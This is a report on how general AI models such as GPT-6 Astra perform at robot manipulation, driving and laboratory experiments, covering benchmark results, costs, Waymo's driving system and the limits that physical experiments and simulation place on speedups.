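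GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify where a robot's gripper should go without relying on a separate robot model. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026), an agent based on it succeeded in 74.8 per cent of attempts in Nvidia's simulated test RoboLab-120, compared with 51.0 per cent for the best specialised model. In November OpenAI closed its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its general research group. A roboticist quoted in Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) said that OpenAI probably regards robotics as "no longer a special problem". The company was also under pressure to cut costs, so the decision is weak evidence about robotics.

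*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) evaluates the model on 12 benchmarks. Before each task, GPT-6 Astra studied recorded demonstrations and wrote itself a package of notes, example movements and small programs. On one test, this raised its success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent without changing its parameters. The model is a general reasoner, but it relied on expertise that it looked up in recordings of practice and that a manual would leave out. The package helped much less when the new task differed from the demonstrations.

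Allowing up to ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo, a manipulation benchmark, to 81.9 per cent, because the model often detected a failed grasp and tried again. It lost much of this advantage on real robots, where an arm can't keep trying after it has knocked a cup off the table. Someone also has to record demonstrations first.

Success on real robots depends heavily on the task. In the tests that 机器之心 describes, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. On XDOF's 16 tasks, which are harder on average, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 per cent two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials.

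Specialised systems still lead in some kinds of manipulation. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compared four language models on a simulated test called RoboColiseum. The models did better than specialised policies at following instructions and judging space, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports, but all four lost to a dedicated policy at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one case a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles. Some other manipulation errors would probably be harder to correct with an instruction.

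Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. A general model may therefore use a walking controller much as it uses a chess engine.

Cost is another limit. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among all robot policies. On real robots, however, the best one finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. A person earning $20 an hour would cost $10 for the same half hour and would probably need much less time.

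Playground also suspects that developers have begun training these models for robots. Among earlier language models, skill at controlling robots rose with skill at programming. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores predict, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times the predicted odds. If Playground is right, the latest gains come partly from training general models in a specific domain, as may have happened with the cheap models near the top of the legal rankings. Playground says public results can't confirm the cause.

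### Driving

Driving is probably the most widely deployed physical skill that machines have learned from data. By September 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

This is mostly a specialist system. The cars carry laser scanners, radar and cameras chosen for the job, use detailed maps of each city, and run models trained on driving. Ngo predicted that training for a single task would produce excellent self-driving cars before general models did, which looks right so far. Williams mentions that GPT-6 Astra has also driven a car, though only in a car park.

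Physical work differs from cognitive work partly because it can require fast responses. If a model pauses for three seconds while moving a block on a table, it only wastes time. The same pause could kill someone on a motorway, because a car going 100 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres in three seconds.

Waymo uses general knowledge to handle rare events. In December 2025 it described a design with two components. A fast one combines the sensor data, and a slower one interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The slower component is based on Google's general model Gemini, with further training on driving. Few cars will record enough burning vehicles for a model to learn from, but Gemini was trained on text about fire. Waymo then uses these large models to train smaller ones that are small enough to run in the car.

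Driving also suits specialised systems better than most physical work. The market is huge, every car has much the same controls, and each vehicle can collect data while it earns money. A robot that repairs church organs would have none of these advantages. But people learn to drive in a few dozen hours, because they already know how objects move and what a child chasing a ball is likely to do. If a general model learned as efficiently, Waymo's millions of miles of driving would be much less of an advantage.

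### Experiments and simulators

Laboratory science is mostly cognitive work, but much of it proceeds at the speed of physical experiments. Suppose a project involves 10 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of experiments. If thinking takes up a share $p$ of the time and a machine does it $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $s = 100$, the overall speedup is only about 1.25, so the project still takes 40 weeks. A better reasoner would help more by choosing its experiments well. If it needed half as many experiments, the project would take 20 weeks.

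Automation can also run many experiments at once. In early 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells and cut the cost of making it by 40 per cent. But GPT-5 still had to wait for the results of each round before it could plan the next. Some waits can't be shortened at all. Finding out whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes at least five years.

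For some physical skills, though, simulation makes practice almost as quick as it is in programming. HOVER learned to control a humanoid entirely in simulation, where a year of movement took about 50 minutes on one graphics chip. At that speed, simulating 200,000 hours of movement, which 100 robots would need a year to record, takes about 19 hours. *Simulation and Human Mocap* reports that the controller then worked on a real robot without further training. By 2026 researchers were connecting fast walking controllers to slow general models, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that the combination could handle objects with a real humanoid.

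Walking is relatively easy to simulate because it mostly involves stiff limbs and a hard floor. Cloth is harder to simulate because it folds in countless ways and sticks to itself, so a policy that succeeds with a simulated shirt may fail with a real one. As in contract law, feedback on laundry is therefore slower and more expensive to get than feedback on walking.

General models may help by building better simulators. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which a researcher gave GPT-6 Astra video and movement data from a real robot. The model calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene and worked out the physical settings for a simulation in which a robot could practise. Part of the skill of a specialist policy trained there would come from the general model, although the policy would still have to try the task in the real world at some point.
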